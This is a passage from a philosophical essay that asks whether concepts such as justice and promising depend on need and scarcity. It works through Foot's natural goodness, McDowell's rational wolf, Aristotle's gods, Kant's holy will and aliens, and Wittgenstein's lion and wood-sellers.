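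3. Promising lets people get each other to do things when those other means are not available.
4. So human beings need the practice of promising.

In this argument, people need others to act, and they can need this even when goods are not scarce. Foot's example is a parent who wants someone to look after her children after her death. Even with unlimited food, somebody would have to bring the children up, and the parent could no longer make anyone do it.

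It is less clear that only promising could meet this need. A neighbour known for sticking to his plans might announce that he will take the children. But an announcement leaves him free to change his mind, and the mother wants to know that he will not feel free to do so. T. M. Scanlon explains the duty to keep promises by the expectations that people deliberately create by promising. Nieswandt objects that a chief executive can assure shareholders that the company will grow, knowing that they want this assurance, without promising anything.

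### Binding one's own will and other people's

Anscombe also asked how words could create an obligation. She imagined a paralysing device attached to a man's nervous system. When he says "Let there hereby be a constraint upon me" against doing something, the device makes him unable to do it. A promise has no such mechanism. If Juliet promises to collect the children from school, she can still leave them there, but it would be wrong to.

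This wrong is hard to explain without going in a circle. It is the wrong of breaking a promise, and a promise is a sign that makes it wrong not to do what one has said. Anscombe, who credited the circle to Hume, illustrated it with an invented word. If you "blip" a statement about what you will do, you make it an offence not to do it, but the offence is going against a blip, so nobody could learn from this what blipping is.

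Anscombe thought that people learn what it is for a rule to require something by taking part in a practice. A child learning chess hears "You have to move your king", although he could plainly move another piece. As the other players correct him, he learns what "have to" means here along with the game. Anscombe thought that people come to understand promises in much the same way, and that no definition could replace this training.

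Foot contrasts us with beings who would not need promising. In *Does moral subjectivism rest on a mistake?* (2000), she remarks that things would be different if we could bind other people's future wills by some kind of mind control. We lack that power, she says, just as animals that hunt together lack the tiger's ability to catch prey alone. With such a power, the dying mother would not need her neighbour's promise to bring up her children, because she could fix his will so that he could not fail to do it.

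This supports a version of the use claim, but only for promising. Beings who could control one another's wills would urgently need to settle who may bind whom. If the neighbour woke up to find himself committed to raising four children, he could object that nobody had asked him. People would want assurance about how others would use this power, and they might need promises to get it unless they could control that too. Mind control would also not provide everything that promises do. A woman in hospital would probably not value a friend's visit in the same way if she had made him come.

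These beings could probably understand our promises. If they played chess, they would already know how a rule can forbid a move that a player is able to make. They would only have to learn another practice with rules, and people can learn chess without needing anything from the other player. Understanding a promise may therefore require experience of some practice with rules, but that is different from requiring need or scarcity.

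### What an oak, a wolf and a human being need

Foot set out her full theory in *Natural Goodness* (2001). Voorhoeve, who interviewed her in 2002, explains that she treats moral judgement as part of a kind of evaluation that applies only to living things. A knife is good if it serves our purposes, but an oak can have good roots whether or not anybody has a use for it.

The theory starts from descriptions of how a kind of living thing lives, such as "wolves hunt in packs". These descriptions are not statistical. It is true that acorns grow into oaks, even though most never do. Foot took this idea from Michael Thompson's work on life forms, the natural kinds that set what is normal or defective in their members. In *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, Thompson points out that we need a life form even to identify a living thing's parts. A mass of cells that is a leaf on a sugar maple might be a diseased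 growth on another plant.

Only some of these descriptions matter for evaluation. Foot supposes that the blue patch on a blue tit's head plays no part in how the bird survives or reproduces. If so, a blue tit without the patch is unusual but not defective. An owl's night vision does play such a part. Once we know what a kind of living thing needs to live in its characteristic way, we can judge its members by that standard.

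| Kind | How it lives | What this requires | A defective member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | Stands upright for many years and draws water from the soil | Deep, sturdy roots | Has weak, shallow roots |
| Owl | Hunts at night | Seeing in the dark | Has poor night vision |
| Wolf | Hunts in packs | Joining the hunt | Eats but does not hunt |
| Human being | Relies on other people's word | Treating a promise as a reason to act | Ignores promises whenever it suits |

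Foot judges the wolf by what wolves need as a kind, not by what benefits him. His defect need not harm him, and he may outlive the others if the pack feeds him anyway.

Human beings need different things from other animals. In a passage quoted in *Furthering Philippa Foot*, an online discussion of her work, Foot says that we do not have to dive like gannets or see in the dark like owls, but we do need enough memory and concentration to learn language. She also says that human parents, like lionesses, are defective if they do not teach their young the skills they need to survive. But she thinks human good includes more than surviving and having children. Someone may have good reasons for choosing not to have children, and that choice need not be a defect.

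Foot's step to morality depends on how human beings act. She thought that other animals go for good things they see, while human beings go for what they see *as* good. Because we act on reasons, we can be defective in recognising them. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Philippa Foot*, she said our way of life depends on strangers not thinking "it all right to kill us" when they find us asleep, or to take the tools we need for the next day. A man who saw no reason not to rob a sleeper would have a defective will, much as an owl may have defective eyes.

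### A species without the virtue of justice

In a footnote, Thompson separates two parts of Foot's theory. The general part, which he calls "formal Footianism", explains what reasons and values are in terms of what is naturally good for a life form, and it would apply to any thinking creature. The local part, which he also calls "substantive", holds that justice and prudence are virtues in human beings. The general part could still be true if prudence were the only human virtue, which would make the local part false.

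The general theory therefore allows for an intelligent species that does not need justice. Thompson also mentions Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias* who thought justice made the strong harmless. Callicles may have been wrong about us, but on the general theory there could be another species he would be right about.

Octopuses suggest what such a species might be like. They mostly live alone, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch. Suppose their descendants could reason but still lived this way. They would need prudence, for instance to remember which dens were safe, but might have no need for fair shares or promises. One of them could still study human beings and learn that we need justice, as a botanist learns what oaks need. It might understand what justice is without having any reason of its own to be just.

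If the general theory is correct, the octopus and the human can share the thin concept "good", since each judges a creature by what its kind needs. The thick concept "just" would have a place only in the human's life. On this theory, need affects who has a reason to live by the concept of justice, but the theory does not imply that only beings with that need could understand it.

The local part depends on facts about human nature, and Schwartz (2017) argues that nobody can describe human nature fully enough to settle moral disputes. That objection is strong for questions such as how much inequality a society should allow. It is weaker for promising, because we can know that people depend on one another's word without a complete account of human nature.

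### The wolf that asks why

In "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. Wolves need to cooperate when they hunt, and an ordinary wolf joins in without deliberating. The rational wolf can think of alternatives, such as idling through the hunt and taking his share of the kill anyway, and he can ask why he should do what wolves need.

A simple example shows why he might ask. Six wolves share every kill equally, and an elk provides 60 kilograms of meat. Each wolf that hunts adds ten percentage points to the chance of a kill, but uses the energy in 2 kilograms of meat. If all six hunt, each can expect 6 kilograms and uses 2, which leaves 4. If one trots along at the back instead, he can expect 5 and uses nothing. If they all do this, they all starve. So wolves need to hunt together, but this wolf does better by idling, as long as the others don't notice.

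McDowell points out that "human beings have thirty-two teeth" does not imply that I have thirty-two, and "wolves need to cooperate" does not imply that a particular wolf needs to. Even if it did, McDowell thinks there would still be a problem, because a creature with reason can step back from any natural impulse and ask whether to act on it. A rational wolf could treat what wolves need as only one consideration, and decide that it doesn't matter to him.

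McDowell thought that there are reasons to be just, and that a good upbringing gives people a "second nature" that enables them to recognise those reasons. People with this outlook can question parts of it by relying on other parts, but they cannot use facts about their species to prove it to someone who shares none of it.

### A Footian reply

The wolf seems to assume that he has a reason to hunt only if hunting would get him something he wants. Foot herself once found this assumption natural, and in 1958 she tried to show that justice benefits the just person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot*, she later thought this view faced a problem because a just person must be ready to act against her own interests. The notes add Gavin Lawrence's point that Foot had claimed only that justice benefits the just person in general, not in every case.

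In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), Foot argued that a moral "should" applies to people even when the action would not serve their interests or desires, just as the rules of etiquette apply to people who don't care about etiquette. But she thought that such people might have no reason to comply. In her later essay, which *Furthering Philippa Foot* also quotes, she says that her mistake was to assume that all reasons depend on the agent's desires.

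Prudence gives her a good argument against that assumption. Suppose the wolf eats his whole winter store in autumn because he does not care what happens to him then. Most people would call this foolish and would think he had a reason to save food even though he did not care. If he can have a reason to protect his future without wanting to, then his not wanting to be fair to the pack is not enough to show that he has no reason to be.

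A Footian can also say that the wolf misunderstands his reason to hunt. A just person visits her friend in hospital because she promised to, not in order to be a good specimen of humanity. Human needs explain why acting on such a reason is part of reasoning well. Likewise, the wolf's reason to hunt would be that he agreed to, or that the others will go hungry, not that he ought to be a good wolf.

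It also matters that there is only one rational wolf. Facts about ordinary wolves concern animals that hunt without asking why. If a whole species of wolves could talk and deliberate, they would probably have to rely on each other's word and would need members who treated an agreement to hunt as a reason to hunt. Foot could then say that an idler among them reasoned badly, but she could say much less about a single wolf whose mind is unlike any other wolf's.

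These replies make it reasonable to doubt that all reasons come from desires, but they do not show that reasons come from what a species needs. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which makes the females ready to breed again sooner. Suppose lions became rational but still reproduced this way. A male who spared the cubs might be defective by the standard of his species, but the cubs' fear and pain would still seem to give him a reason to spare them.

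Foot could answer that rational lions would have a different good from ordinary lions, just as human good involves more than leaving many descendants. But then she has to say which ways of living would be good for them. If her standard already includes concern for the cubs, the lions' needs do not explain why that concern is good. If her standard leaves out that concern, whether the lions should spare the cubs depends on how their kind happens to live.

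Thompson seems to prefer a standard that is moral from the start. Discussing another of Thompson's papers in *Reading for August*, Pierre-Normand (2016) explains that Thompson denies that we learn from biology what is good for human beings in the sense that matters to ethics. Thompson thinks we can know some of this without observation, as members of the kind. If so, Foot is not trying to derive morality from natural history, but she also has less to offer someone who asks, from outside, why the needs of his species should matter to him.

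### The practice and the single promise

Need also explains why people have the practice of promising better than it explains why someone should keep a particular promise. In *Natural Goodness*, Foot describes how the explorer Nikolai Miklouho-Maclay promised a Malay servant never to photograph him. One day he found the man asleep and was tempted to take a picture, but he kept his promise. The servant would never have known, and one secret photograph would not have damaged the practice of promising. Maclay still had a reason not to take the picture, because he had given his word.

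Nieswandt thinks Anscombe's theory has room for this, because it separates the need for a practice from the duties within it. The reason people should be able to reserve seats at all may be that property serves some human good, but the reason you must leave a particular seat is that another passenger bought the ticket for it. Nieswandt argues that the benefits of property are a background condition for this duty, not its direct justification. The passenger has a right to the seat only if the practice does some good. Anscombe could therefore say that a customary right is sometimes really "a customary wrong", as when a custom lets a creditor take a debtor's children.

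*John Hare's God's Command*, from Moral Apologetics, presents an objection to deriving an obligation to keep promises from facts alone. Anyone who concludes that a man must do something because he promised already accepts the rule that people should keep promises. An anthropologist could report that certain words count as a promise on an island without thinking that anyone there ought to keep such promises.

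This seems right about a single promise, but need can still help someone decide whether to support the rule. The dying mother has a strong reason to want people to keep their promises, and so does anyone who may one day be in her place. However, the wolf can have the same kind of reason to want the others to hunt, without hunting himself. So need can justify a practice without giving each member a sufficient reason to do his part. That reason has to come from the agreement he made or from what he owes the others.

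Need can give a reason more directly, as with the unconscious traveller beside the well, but that reason comes from her own need rather than from what humans need as a kind.

Vogler discusses Anscombe's later insistence that we cannot understand crucial parts of ethics through Aristotelian necessity. Murder is a plausible example. Human beings need a rule against killing, but a man who murders a hermit wrongs the hermit even if nobody else finds out or feels less safe.

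## Beings that need nothing: Aristotle's gods and Kant's holy will

Foot thought justice was a virtue in humans because of what humans need, so her theory gives no reason to expect it in a being that needs nothing. Aristotle had already concluded this about the gods in the fourth century BC. Kant disagreed, because he thought the moral law holds for every being that can reason, and that a perfect being would differ from us only in never being tempted to break it.

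### Gods who return deposits

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks which activity makes for the happiest life. Everyone supposes that the gods are happier than anyone else, so he considers what they could be doing. He starts with just acts, and asks whether the gods will not "seem absurd if they make contracts and return deposits". A god who left a deposit with someone for safekeeping would have to own something he could lose and be unable to guard it himself.

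Aristotle denies on similar grounds that the gods have courage, generosity or moderation. He argues that the gods are alive and cannot be asleep for ever like Endymion in the myth, so they must be active in some way. If they neither act nor make things, only contemplation is left. He concludes that the human activity most like the gods' contemplation is the happiest. But human beings cannot live by contemplation alone, because they live among other people, and a just man needs money to repay what others have done for him.

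The passage gives two reasons for denying that gods act justly: they have no occasion to, and such dealings would be too trivial for them. The second reason, about dignity, would apply even to a god who had borrowed something. Aristotle gives a clearer reason in Book 5, Chapter 9, where he says that just acts take place between those who share in good things and "can have too much or too little of them". He presumes that the gods cannot have too much. He does not count their lack of justice as a fault. In Book 7 he says that a god has neither virtue nor vice, and that the divine state is higher than virtue.

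Aristotle applies the same idea to politics. In the *Politics*, he says that anyone who cannot live in society, or is too self-sufficient to need it, "must be either a beast or a god" and is no part of a city. He also observes that trade depends on need, since people who do not need one another do not exchange corn for wine.

The gods of Greek myth were less detached. Athena and Poseidon both wanted to be the patron of Athens and held a contest for it. Neither needed the city, but if Athena had bribed the judges, Poseidon could have complained that the contest was unfair. Aristotle would not have accepted this as a case about gods, because he thought people imagine the gods' lives to be like their own. Even if he is right about the myths, the contest shows that having no needs is not enough to put a being beyond justice. It must also have no wants that others could frustrate, or no dealings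 with anyone.

### Hume's solitary species

Unlike Aristotle's gods, the members of Hume's self-sufficient species have needs, though each can live and reproduce alone. Hume argues that restraint towards others would serve no purpose for such beings, so no reasonable one would practise it. Each would love only himself and put himself first on every occasion.

The story removes dependence, contact and affection together. Suppose we restore only contact, and two of these beings meet at a spring in a drought. Neither would gain from working with the other, but each could injure the other, and taking turns to drink would spare them a fight. They now have a use for a rule, though they are as self-sufficient as before. So their isolation seems to matter more than their self-sufficiency.

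If these beings are also incapable of conversation, as Hume says, they may well have no concept of justice, because they would never have lived with anyone. They would have no concept of gossip for the same reason. Their lacking the concept of justice would therefore not show that need or scarcity is part of what "justice" means.

### Nussbaum's spheres of experience

Martha Nussbaum (1987), in *Non-Relative Virtues*, developed Aristotle's view into a theory of how words for virtues get their meaning. She was answering relativists, who held that each society's list of virtues merely reflects its own traditions. She pointed out that Aristotle introduces each virtue by naming a sphere of life in which nearly every human being has to make choices. The virtue is then whatever choosing and responding well in that sphere consists of. Four of the spheres on her list match the virtues that Aristotle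 denied to the gods.

| Sphere of experience | Virtue | Why Aristotle's gods fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of serious harm, especially death | Courage | They would have to run risks |
| Bodily appetites and their pleasures | Moderation | They have no bad appetites |
| Managing one's property where others are concerned | Generosity | They have no money and nobody to give it to |
| Distribution of limited resources | Justice | They make no contracts and cannot have too much |

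Her model is Aristotle's account of the word "thunder". People hear a noise in the clouds and name it before anyone knows what it is. At first, "thunder" means only "that noise, whatever it is", which she calls a nominal definition. Someone who thinks Zeus makes the noise and someone who explains it scientifically are therefore disagreeing about the same thing.

Societies can disagree about justice in the same way. The Greek city of Cyme convicted a man of murder whenever the prosecutor could produce enough of his own relatives as witnesses. Aristotle called such customs stupid. If "just" meant "in keeping with our traditions", the people of Cyme could have agreed with everything he said and still kept their law. On Nussbaum's account, they and Aristotle gave different answers to the same question, and Aristotle's was better. No human can avoid the question, because everyone acts well or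 badly in each sphere of life.

Nussbaum considers the objection that people hear thunder itself but experience only the problem that justice is supposed to solve, and one problem may have several solutions. She accepts that more than one account of a virtue may survive the debate, but thinks eliminating the bad ones would still be an achievement. A deeper objection is that culture shapes the experiences too, so that people in different societies do not even fear death or feel hunger in the same way. She agrees that nobody's experience is free of interpretation. But she points out that human bodies use food in much the same way everywhere, and that people from different cultures do manage to discuss hunger and fair distribution.

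This explains well how human beings can disagree about justice, but it doesn't cover the gods. A miser is bad at distributing limited resources, while a god who never has to distribute any is neither good nor bad at it. Nussbaum goes further and reads Aristotle as saying that only human beings have concepts such as "just" and "unjust", because animals cannot form them and gods lack the experience of limits that gives such concepts a point.

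The texts give less support to the claim about the gods' concepts. In the *Politics*, Aristotle says that only humans have a sense of justice, but he is comparing them with other animals. Nussbaum grants in a note that this discussion does not explicitly say that gods lack the virtues, and she cites passages in the *Ethics* that do. But a being can lack a virtue and still have the concept of it, just as a man with no children can know what a good father is.

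The result also depends on how we describe the sphere. Aristotle's introductory list postpones justice for later treatment, and Nussbaum supplied the entry about limited resources herself. That entry fits her own example poorly, because the law in Cyme was unjust to the accused for reasons other than scarcity. We could say instead that justice concerns any dealings in which someone can get less than he is due. That would cover both the trial and Poseidon's complaint. But "due" already presupposes justice, so this description could not explain how "justice" first got its meaning. Nussbaum's narrower description avoids this circularity but leaves out injustices that have nothing to do with scarcity.

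### Whether the spheres could change

A follower of Marx can object that some of these spheres are not permanent. Aristotle complained that abolishing private property would leave people with no opportunity to be generous. The Marxist answers that if people can live without private property, they can also live without the virtue of managing it well. They might also be able to live without justice. If communism removed the problem that justice addresses, listing justice as a virtue would make people accept as permanent a condition they could have escaped.

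Nussbaum concedes that she can imagine a human life without property, so she leaves open whether the virtues connected with it belong on the list. But she thinks that we could not give up our mortality, or our need for food, drink and other people's help, without becoming a different kind of being. She says an immortal's values and virtues would be so different from ours that we should not regard it as engaged in the same search for a good life. She also doubts that communism would remove the need for justice, because removing one problem usually introduces another. For example, people who own nothing lose the freedom to give things away. She thinks even a god's life has limits, since a god can never know the value of struggling against limitation.

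Her doubts about communism are reasonable, and they agree with what Heller and others said about the conflicts that would remain amid plenty. Her argument about immortals is weaker. It may show that an immortal's good would differ from ours, but immortals could still lie to one another, or lock someone up for something he didn't do. And the limit she finds in a god's life, that it lacks the satisfaction of struggle, does not bring gods back into the sphere of justice, because they still have nothing to divide.

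### Kant's law for every rational being

In the *Treatise*, Hume rejected the view that right and wrong are the same for every rational being and bind even God. Morality moves people to act, and he thought reason could not do that by itself. On his view, we can use reason to learn that something we want exists, or how to get it, but we must already want it.

Kant defended a view of this kind in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he says that the command not to lie does not hold only for human beings. His argument runs roughly as follows:

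1. A moral law binds people whatever they happen to want. If lying is wrong, it is wrong even for someone who would gain by it.
2. Human needs and feelings cannot explain this, because they vary and might have been different.
3. So the law's authority must come from something shared by every being that can act on principles, and that is reason.
4. So the law holds for every rational being.

Kant answered Hume's doubt about reason with an example in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). A prince threatens to execute a man unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but he will admit that he could, even though he loves his life. Hume could reply that the man also hates the thought of being a perjurer, and that this feeling would move him. The example explains why Kant thought our desires could not be the source of a duty, though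 it does not settle the matter.

Kant discussed other rational beings throughout his career, from his early work on the heavens to the *Groundwork* and the *Anthropology* (Herrero Olivera 2021). When he told us to respect "humanity", he mainly meant the capacity to set ends for oneself by reason, which a god or a Martian could also have. Tolley (2022) notes that leading interpretations nevertheless emphasise human beings themselves as a ground of moral worth. Michael Thompson doubts that shared reason is enough for one being to owe a duty to another.

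### The holy will

Kant calls a will holy if it always and necessarily chooses what the moral law requires, because nothing in it inclines it to do otherwise. Such a will falls under the law, but he says that "ought" does not apply to it. An imperative tells someone to do what he might fail to do. A mathematician who is incapable of making a mistake adds by the same rules as a pupil who makes them often, but only the pupil needs to be told that he ought to carry the one.

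On Kant's view, even "ought" depends on circumstances, because it applies only to beings that can be tempted, whether or not they need anything. An angel might need bread but never be tempted to take anyone else's. It would still have to find out how much bread was its own, but nobody would have to tell it that it ought not to take more. A spiteful god might need nothing but be tempted to lie for fun, so "ought" would apply to him.

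Aristotle and Kant therefore agree that a perfect god has no duties, but for different reasons. Making contracts would be unworthy of Aristotle's god. Kant's holy will would keep any contract it made, acting on the same law that requires us to keep ours.

Even if the moral law does not get its authority from need, some particular duties may depend on it. In the *Groundwork*, Kant considers a prosperous man who decides never to help anyone. Kant says the man could not want everyone to live by that rule, because he will sometimes need help himself. A being that could never need help might be content with the rule. But Kant also says that we must treat other people as ends in themselves, and someone who does so has a reason to help them whether or not he will ever need help. That argument works better for gods, though it still requires that the people to be helped have needs, or at least projects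 that could fail.

Kant kept need out of his account of justice in the legal sense, which he called right. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that right concerns whether one person's choices can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a general law. Other people's needs are a matter for kindness. He did think that right has a place among us partly because the earth is a globe. On an endless plain, people could spread out so far that they never formed a community, but on a globe they cannot avoid one another for ever. The meeting at the spring suggested something similar about Hume's solitary species. In both cases, the parties must come into contact to have any use for justice, but they need not depend on one another's help.

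### Rational beings who think aloud

At the end of his *Anthropology* (1798), Kant imagines rational beings on another planet who can only think aloud, whether awake or asleep, alone or in company. He says that "unless they are all as pure as angels", we cannot conceive how they could live in peace or respect one another.

Alix Cohen (2008) explains in *Kant on Anthropology and Alienology* why Kant might think so. These beings would have the apparent advantage of being unable to deceive one another, but people who voiced every contemptuous thought would constantly quarrel and humiliate each other. Human beings avoid this by keeping some thoughts to themselves and by being polite. Kant did not regard politeness as lying, because everyone knows how to take it, and the duty not to lie does not require telling the whole truth. Cohen adds that the aliens might develop different manners, so that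 it would not be rude to tell someone he was ugly. Kant's prediction assumes that they are like us in every other way.

Several of their duties would differ from ours. A rule against lying would have nothing to forbid, because anyone who planned a lie would announce the plan. A borrower could not make a false promise, because he would also say that he did not mean to repay. Nobody could have a duty to keep a friend's secret, because nobody would be able to keep one. They might need strict rules against standing near people who were asleep, or against holding a passing thought against someone.

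Other duties would stay as they are. A borrower who sincerely meant to repay could change his mind the following week, and the lender would have the same complaint as a human lender. A judge who disliked the accused would say so aloud, which would make his bias easier to detect but no less unfair. Kant can also say that the principle against deceiving people still holds for these beings, although none of them can break it. This resembles G. A. Cohen's view that basic principles do not depend on facts.

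These beings can have the same needs and face the same scarcity as we do, but they differ from us in how much they know of one another's minds. That difference alone is enough to change which rules are useful, so particular rules depend on more than need and scarcity. Our own rules about secrets and politeness depend just as much on our ability to think silently.

Kant's aliens are otherwise very human, perhaps because he had no other model. In *Kant's Aliens*, Clark quotes Kant's remark that we cannot think of any suitable form for a rational being except the human one. Aristotle said something similar about how people picture the gods. This tendency to picture other beings as human is a reason to be cautious about what we feel sure they would think or do.

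### Whether a being without needs could understand justice

Hume imagined a creature that can reason but knows nothing about human nature, trying to work out which rules of property would best keep peace among human beings. Its first thought is to give the most property to the most virtuous people. Hume says this rule would suit a "perfect theocracy", in which an infinitely intelligent being decided each case, but not human beings, who would quarrel over who was most virtuous. The creature could correct its mistake about people by watching them. Hume does not say whether it has needs of its own, but its reasoning would still make sense if it had none.

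If this creature watched the twelve households at the well, it could learn that people fall ill without water and that the well gives each household just enough to get by, even though it has never been thirsty itself. It could then accept that if beings who need water have only just enough to go round, none of them should take three times his share. It does not have to want any water to accept this.

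Nussbaum's theory seems to allow this. She says that the experiences behind a word are "not necessarily our own" and can be those of other members of our linguistic community. Someone deaf from birth can talk about thunder, and a god who learned our language could talk about justice in the same way. A defender of the meaning claim may answer that the god would only be borrowing our word, but it could do more than repeat our verdicts. If one household asked for a sixth bucket because a child had a fever, the god could compare the child's need with what the neighbours would lose, and reach a sensible judgement about a case that nobody had described to it. It would have the concept by a modest standard, although it would not live by it as the villagers do, because it would never have resented getting less than its share.

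A being that needs nothing might even have to be just. Aristotle considered gods only as parties to a contract, but a god could also distribute things. If a god controlled the rain and sent it only to villages that flattered him, the villagers left without any could reasonably call him unjust. His choice would matter because of their needs, even though he needed nothing himself.

It is harder to say whether the villagers can wrong the god. Suppose they promise him a festival in return for rain and then, once the rain has come, decide not to hold it. The god doesn't need the festival and may not even be disappointed. If a broken promise wrongs people only by leaving them worse off, he has no complaint. A Kantian can say that he does, because the villagers gave him their word.

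## Wittgenstein's lion and wood-sellers

The god at the well learned to judge the villagers' quarrels without ever having been thirsty. Anyone who thinks it was only borrowing the villagers' word needs a theory on which a being can apply a word sensibly without sharing its meaning. The most promising source is the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who tied the meaning of words to the activities in which people use them in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). If some of those activities depend on hunger and shortage, beings who never experience either may be unable to mean what we mean by "fair" or "mine".

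### Language-games and forms of life

Early in the book, Wittgenstein describes a builder and an assistant whose whole language is "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". When the builder calls "Slab!", the assistant brings one. Pointing at a slab and saying the word would not be enough to teach him this, because he also has to learn what to do when he hears it. Wittgenstein calls speech together with the actions around it a language-game. In remark 23 he lists many examples, including giving orders, guessing riddles, thanking and praying, and he says that new ones appear and old ones fall out of use.

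In the same remark he says that speaking is part of an activity, "or of a form of life", a phrase he never defines. In §25 he counts commanding, questioning and chatting as part of our natural history, along with walking, eating and drinking, so a form of life seems to include the shared ways of acting and reacting on which language-games rest. Hacker (2015) points out in *Forms of Life* that Wittgenstein used the phrase only three times in the *Investigations*, and denies that it is pivotal to his philosophy. Later writers have often relied on it much more than he did.

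Shared reactions matter because stating a rule doesn't settle how to apply it. Suppose a teacher shows a pupil how to keep adding two. The pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil may take the new explanation differently too. Wittgenstein says that when he has no more justifications to give, he is inclined to say "This is simply what I do." Most children learn to count because they respond to training much as their teachers did. A child who always looked from fingertip to wrist when we pointed at something would be very hard to teach.

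An imagined critic objects that this makes truth a matter of majority opinion. Wittgenstein answers in §241 that people agree in the language they use, and that this is agreement in form of life, not in opinions. But he adds in §242 that communication also requires agreement in judgements. If two surveyors defined a metre the same way but got anything from 40 to 400 metres when they measured the same field each day, they would not have a practice of measuring. Real surveyors can argue over whether a field is 98 or 99 metres long only because their results are usually close.

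Wittgenstein remarks in §240 that mathematicians do not come to blows over whether someone has followed a rule. People do come to blows over what is fair, so the word "fair" must work with much less agreement than "plus", though it still requires some. The neighbours at the well can dispute whether a household with a feverish child may take a sixth bucket, partly because they all agree that a household with no excuse may not take fifteen.

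### From shared judgements to shared needs

In §142, Wittgenstein considers a shopkeeper who weighs a lump of cheese to set its price. Weighing the cheese would lose its point if lumps often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. Wittgenstein comments that to explain why a concept is important, we often have to mention facts so general that people hardly ever state them.

These remarks suggest an argument that shared needs are a condition of shared meaning:

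1. To understand a word is to be able to use it in the activities to which it belongs.
2. No rule or definition settles by itself how to use a word in the next case.
3. So people share a word's meaning only if they mostly agree in how they apply it.
4. They agree because they react in similar ways, and because the world is regular enough for their activities to have a point.
5. For words such as "fair", "mine" and "harm", the reactions that matter come from shared needs.
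6. So beings without those needs could not share the meaning of those words.

The first four steps stay close to Wittgenstein's text, although he did not present them as an argument. The last two go beyond it, since he does not discuss justice in the *Investigations* and says little about ethics there except to advise us to ask how we learned a word like "good".

The best support for the fifth step is Wittgenstein's account in §244 of how a child might learn the word "pain". The child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations and later sentences to use in place of crying. We could add the example of a girl who howls when her brother takes her cake, and who learns to say "That's not fair" instead. In a 1962 essay, the American philosopher Stanley Cavell gave a fuller description than Wittgenstein had of the reactions that speakers must share. He thought we can use words in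 new situations, and expect others to follow us, because we share a sense of what is funny or outrageous, and of what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness. Several of these reactions are relevant to justice, but Cavell did not derive them from hunger or shortage, so someone who accepts his description can still ask whether beings with no needs might be outraged.

The cheese example does not help much with the fifth step either. It relies on the general fact that cheese keeps its size, which has nothing to do with anyone's needs. It also supports only a use claim, since a customer whose cheese had shrunk would still know what weighing was. Wittgenstein goes further in his remark about measuring, where he says that constant results partly determine what we *call* measuring. To establish the meaning claim, a defender would have to show that need likewise partly determines what we call "fair".

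Wittgenstein also made a remark about general facts of nature that counts against the sixth step. In what earlier editions of the *Investigations* printed as Part II, he addressed anyone who thinks our concepts are absolutely the correct ones and that people with other concepts must have missed something. He told this person to imagine some very general facts being different, and said that different concepts would then become intelligible to him. He denied that he was hypothesizing that people would have different concepts if the facts were different. If we can come to understand other concepts by imagining a different world, it is hard to see why a being without needs could not come to understand ours by imagining thirst.

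### The talking lion

Wittgenstein did not argue for his best-known remark about other creatures, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him," which may seem to give the sixth step some support. The remark also comes from Part II of *Philosophical Investigations*, which the editors of the 2009 edition separated from the rest of the book and renamed *Philosophy of Psychology – A Fragment*. They warn that it was work in progress and that Wittgenstein would probably have changed a good deal of it.

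The surrounding remarks suggest a weaker reading than the usual one. Shortly before he mentions the lion, Wittgenstein describes arriving in a country whose traditions are entirely strange to us. We might master the language and still not understand the people, because we could not "find our feet with them". A traveller might translate "He would not eat with me" and have no idea why the speaker is in tears. If Wittgenstein meant this kind of understanding, we might be able to translate everything the lion said and still be baffled by it.

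A lion is also an odd example for anyone who thinks that understanding depends on shared needs, since lions need water, food and sleep, as we do. They are often hungry, can injure one another, and care more about their own pride than about other lions, so they come much closer to Hume's circumstances of justice than Aristotle's gods do. In *Straw Dogs* (2002), the philosopher John Gray reports that John Aspinall, who kept wild animals, said Wittgenstein clearly hadn't spent much time with lions. If a lion said it was hungry while a bigger one guarded the carcass, we would have little difficulty understanding it.

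The lion's moral words might be harder to translate. Male lions tend to eat first, and the cubs may get only what is left. Suppose a talking lioness used a certain word whenever the lions ate in this order. Whether we should translate it as "fair" would depend on how else she used it. She might say that it no longer applied when a male who had eaten his fill kept the cubs away, and the other lions might take her side. Then "fair" could be a good translation, and we would conclude that lions have an unfamiliar view of what males are due. If she kept using the word while the cubs starved, and no lion ever used it to complain or to answer a complaint, "in order of size" would be a better translation. The lions have the same needs in both cases, so sharing our needs is not enough for sharing our concept of fairness.

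### Selling wood by area

Wittgenstein's imagined wood-sellers appear in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, a collection of his later work first published in 1956, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein*. Riegelnik explains in *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers* that they price wood by the area of ground the pile covers, whatever its height. Suppose they charge ten coins a square metre and we charge ten coins a cubic metre. The table shows the price of two cubic metres of wood.

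| Height of the pile | Ground it covers | Their price | Our price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 1 square metre | 10 coins | 20 coins |
| 1 metre | 2 square metres | 20 coins | 20 coins |
| ½ metre | 4 square metres | 40 coins | 20 coins |

Wittgenstein considers how we might convince the wood-sellers that a wider pile need not contain more wood. We could take a pile they call small and spread out the logs until they call it big. But they might reply that it is now a lot of wood and costs more, and we would have nothing further to show them. He thinks we would presumably conclude that they do not mean what we mean by "a lot of wood" and have a different system of payment.

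This system seems unlikely to last. A buyer could pay 20 coins for the pile that is one metre high, restack it at half the height and sell it for 40. He could then buy two more piles like the first and do the same again. After ten rounds he would have 20,480 coins without anyone cutting more wood, provided there was enough wood to buy and the other buyers had enough money.

If nobody ever does this, we will want to know why. Perhaps the buyers are paying for the use of the ground, which the seller could otherwise have used to graze goats. That would make sense, but then "a lot of wood" is a bad translation of what they say. Perhaps the exchange is a ceremony, and nobody minds how much wood or money he ends up with. Wittgenstein reminds us that we also do things with no obvious purpose, such as crowning kings. Or perhaps these people want wood and money just as we do and have never noticed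 the trick.

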